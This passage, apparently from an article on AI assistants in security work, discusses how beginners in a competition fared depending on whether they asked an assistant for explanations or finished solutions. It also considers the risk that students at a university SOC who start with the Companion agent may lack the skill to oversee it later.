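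The competition suggests that the benefit of an AI assistant depends on how people use it. One participant with no experience kept asking the assistant for explanations, used them in the next task and finished second among the beginners. Players who repeatedly asked for a finished solution did badly and probably learned little.

The risk is probably greatest for newcomers. The university SOC trains students, who learn what normal traffic looks like by working through hundreds of dull tickets. Its experienced analysts could overrule the Companion on the tunnel alerts because they had done that work. A student who starts with the agent may never learn this, yet could be approving its actions in a few years. The SOC could run some shifts without the agent and compare how well people investigate on those shifts from one term to the next.
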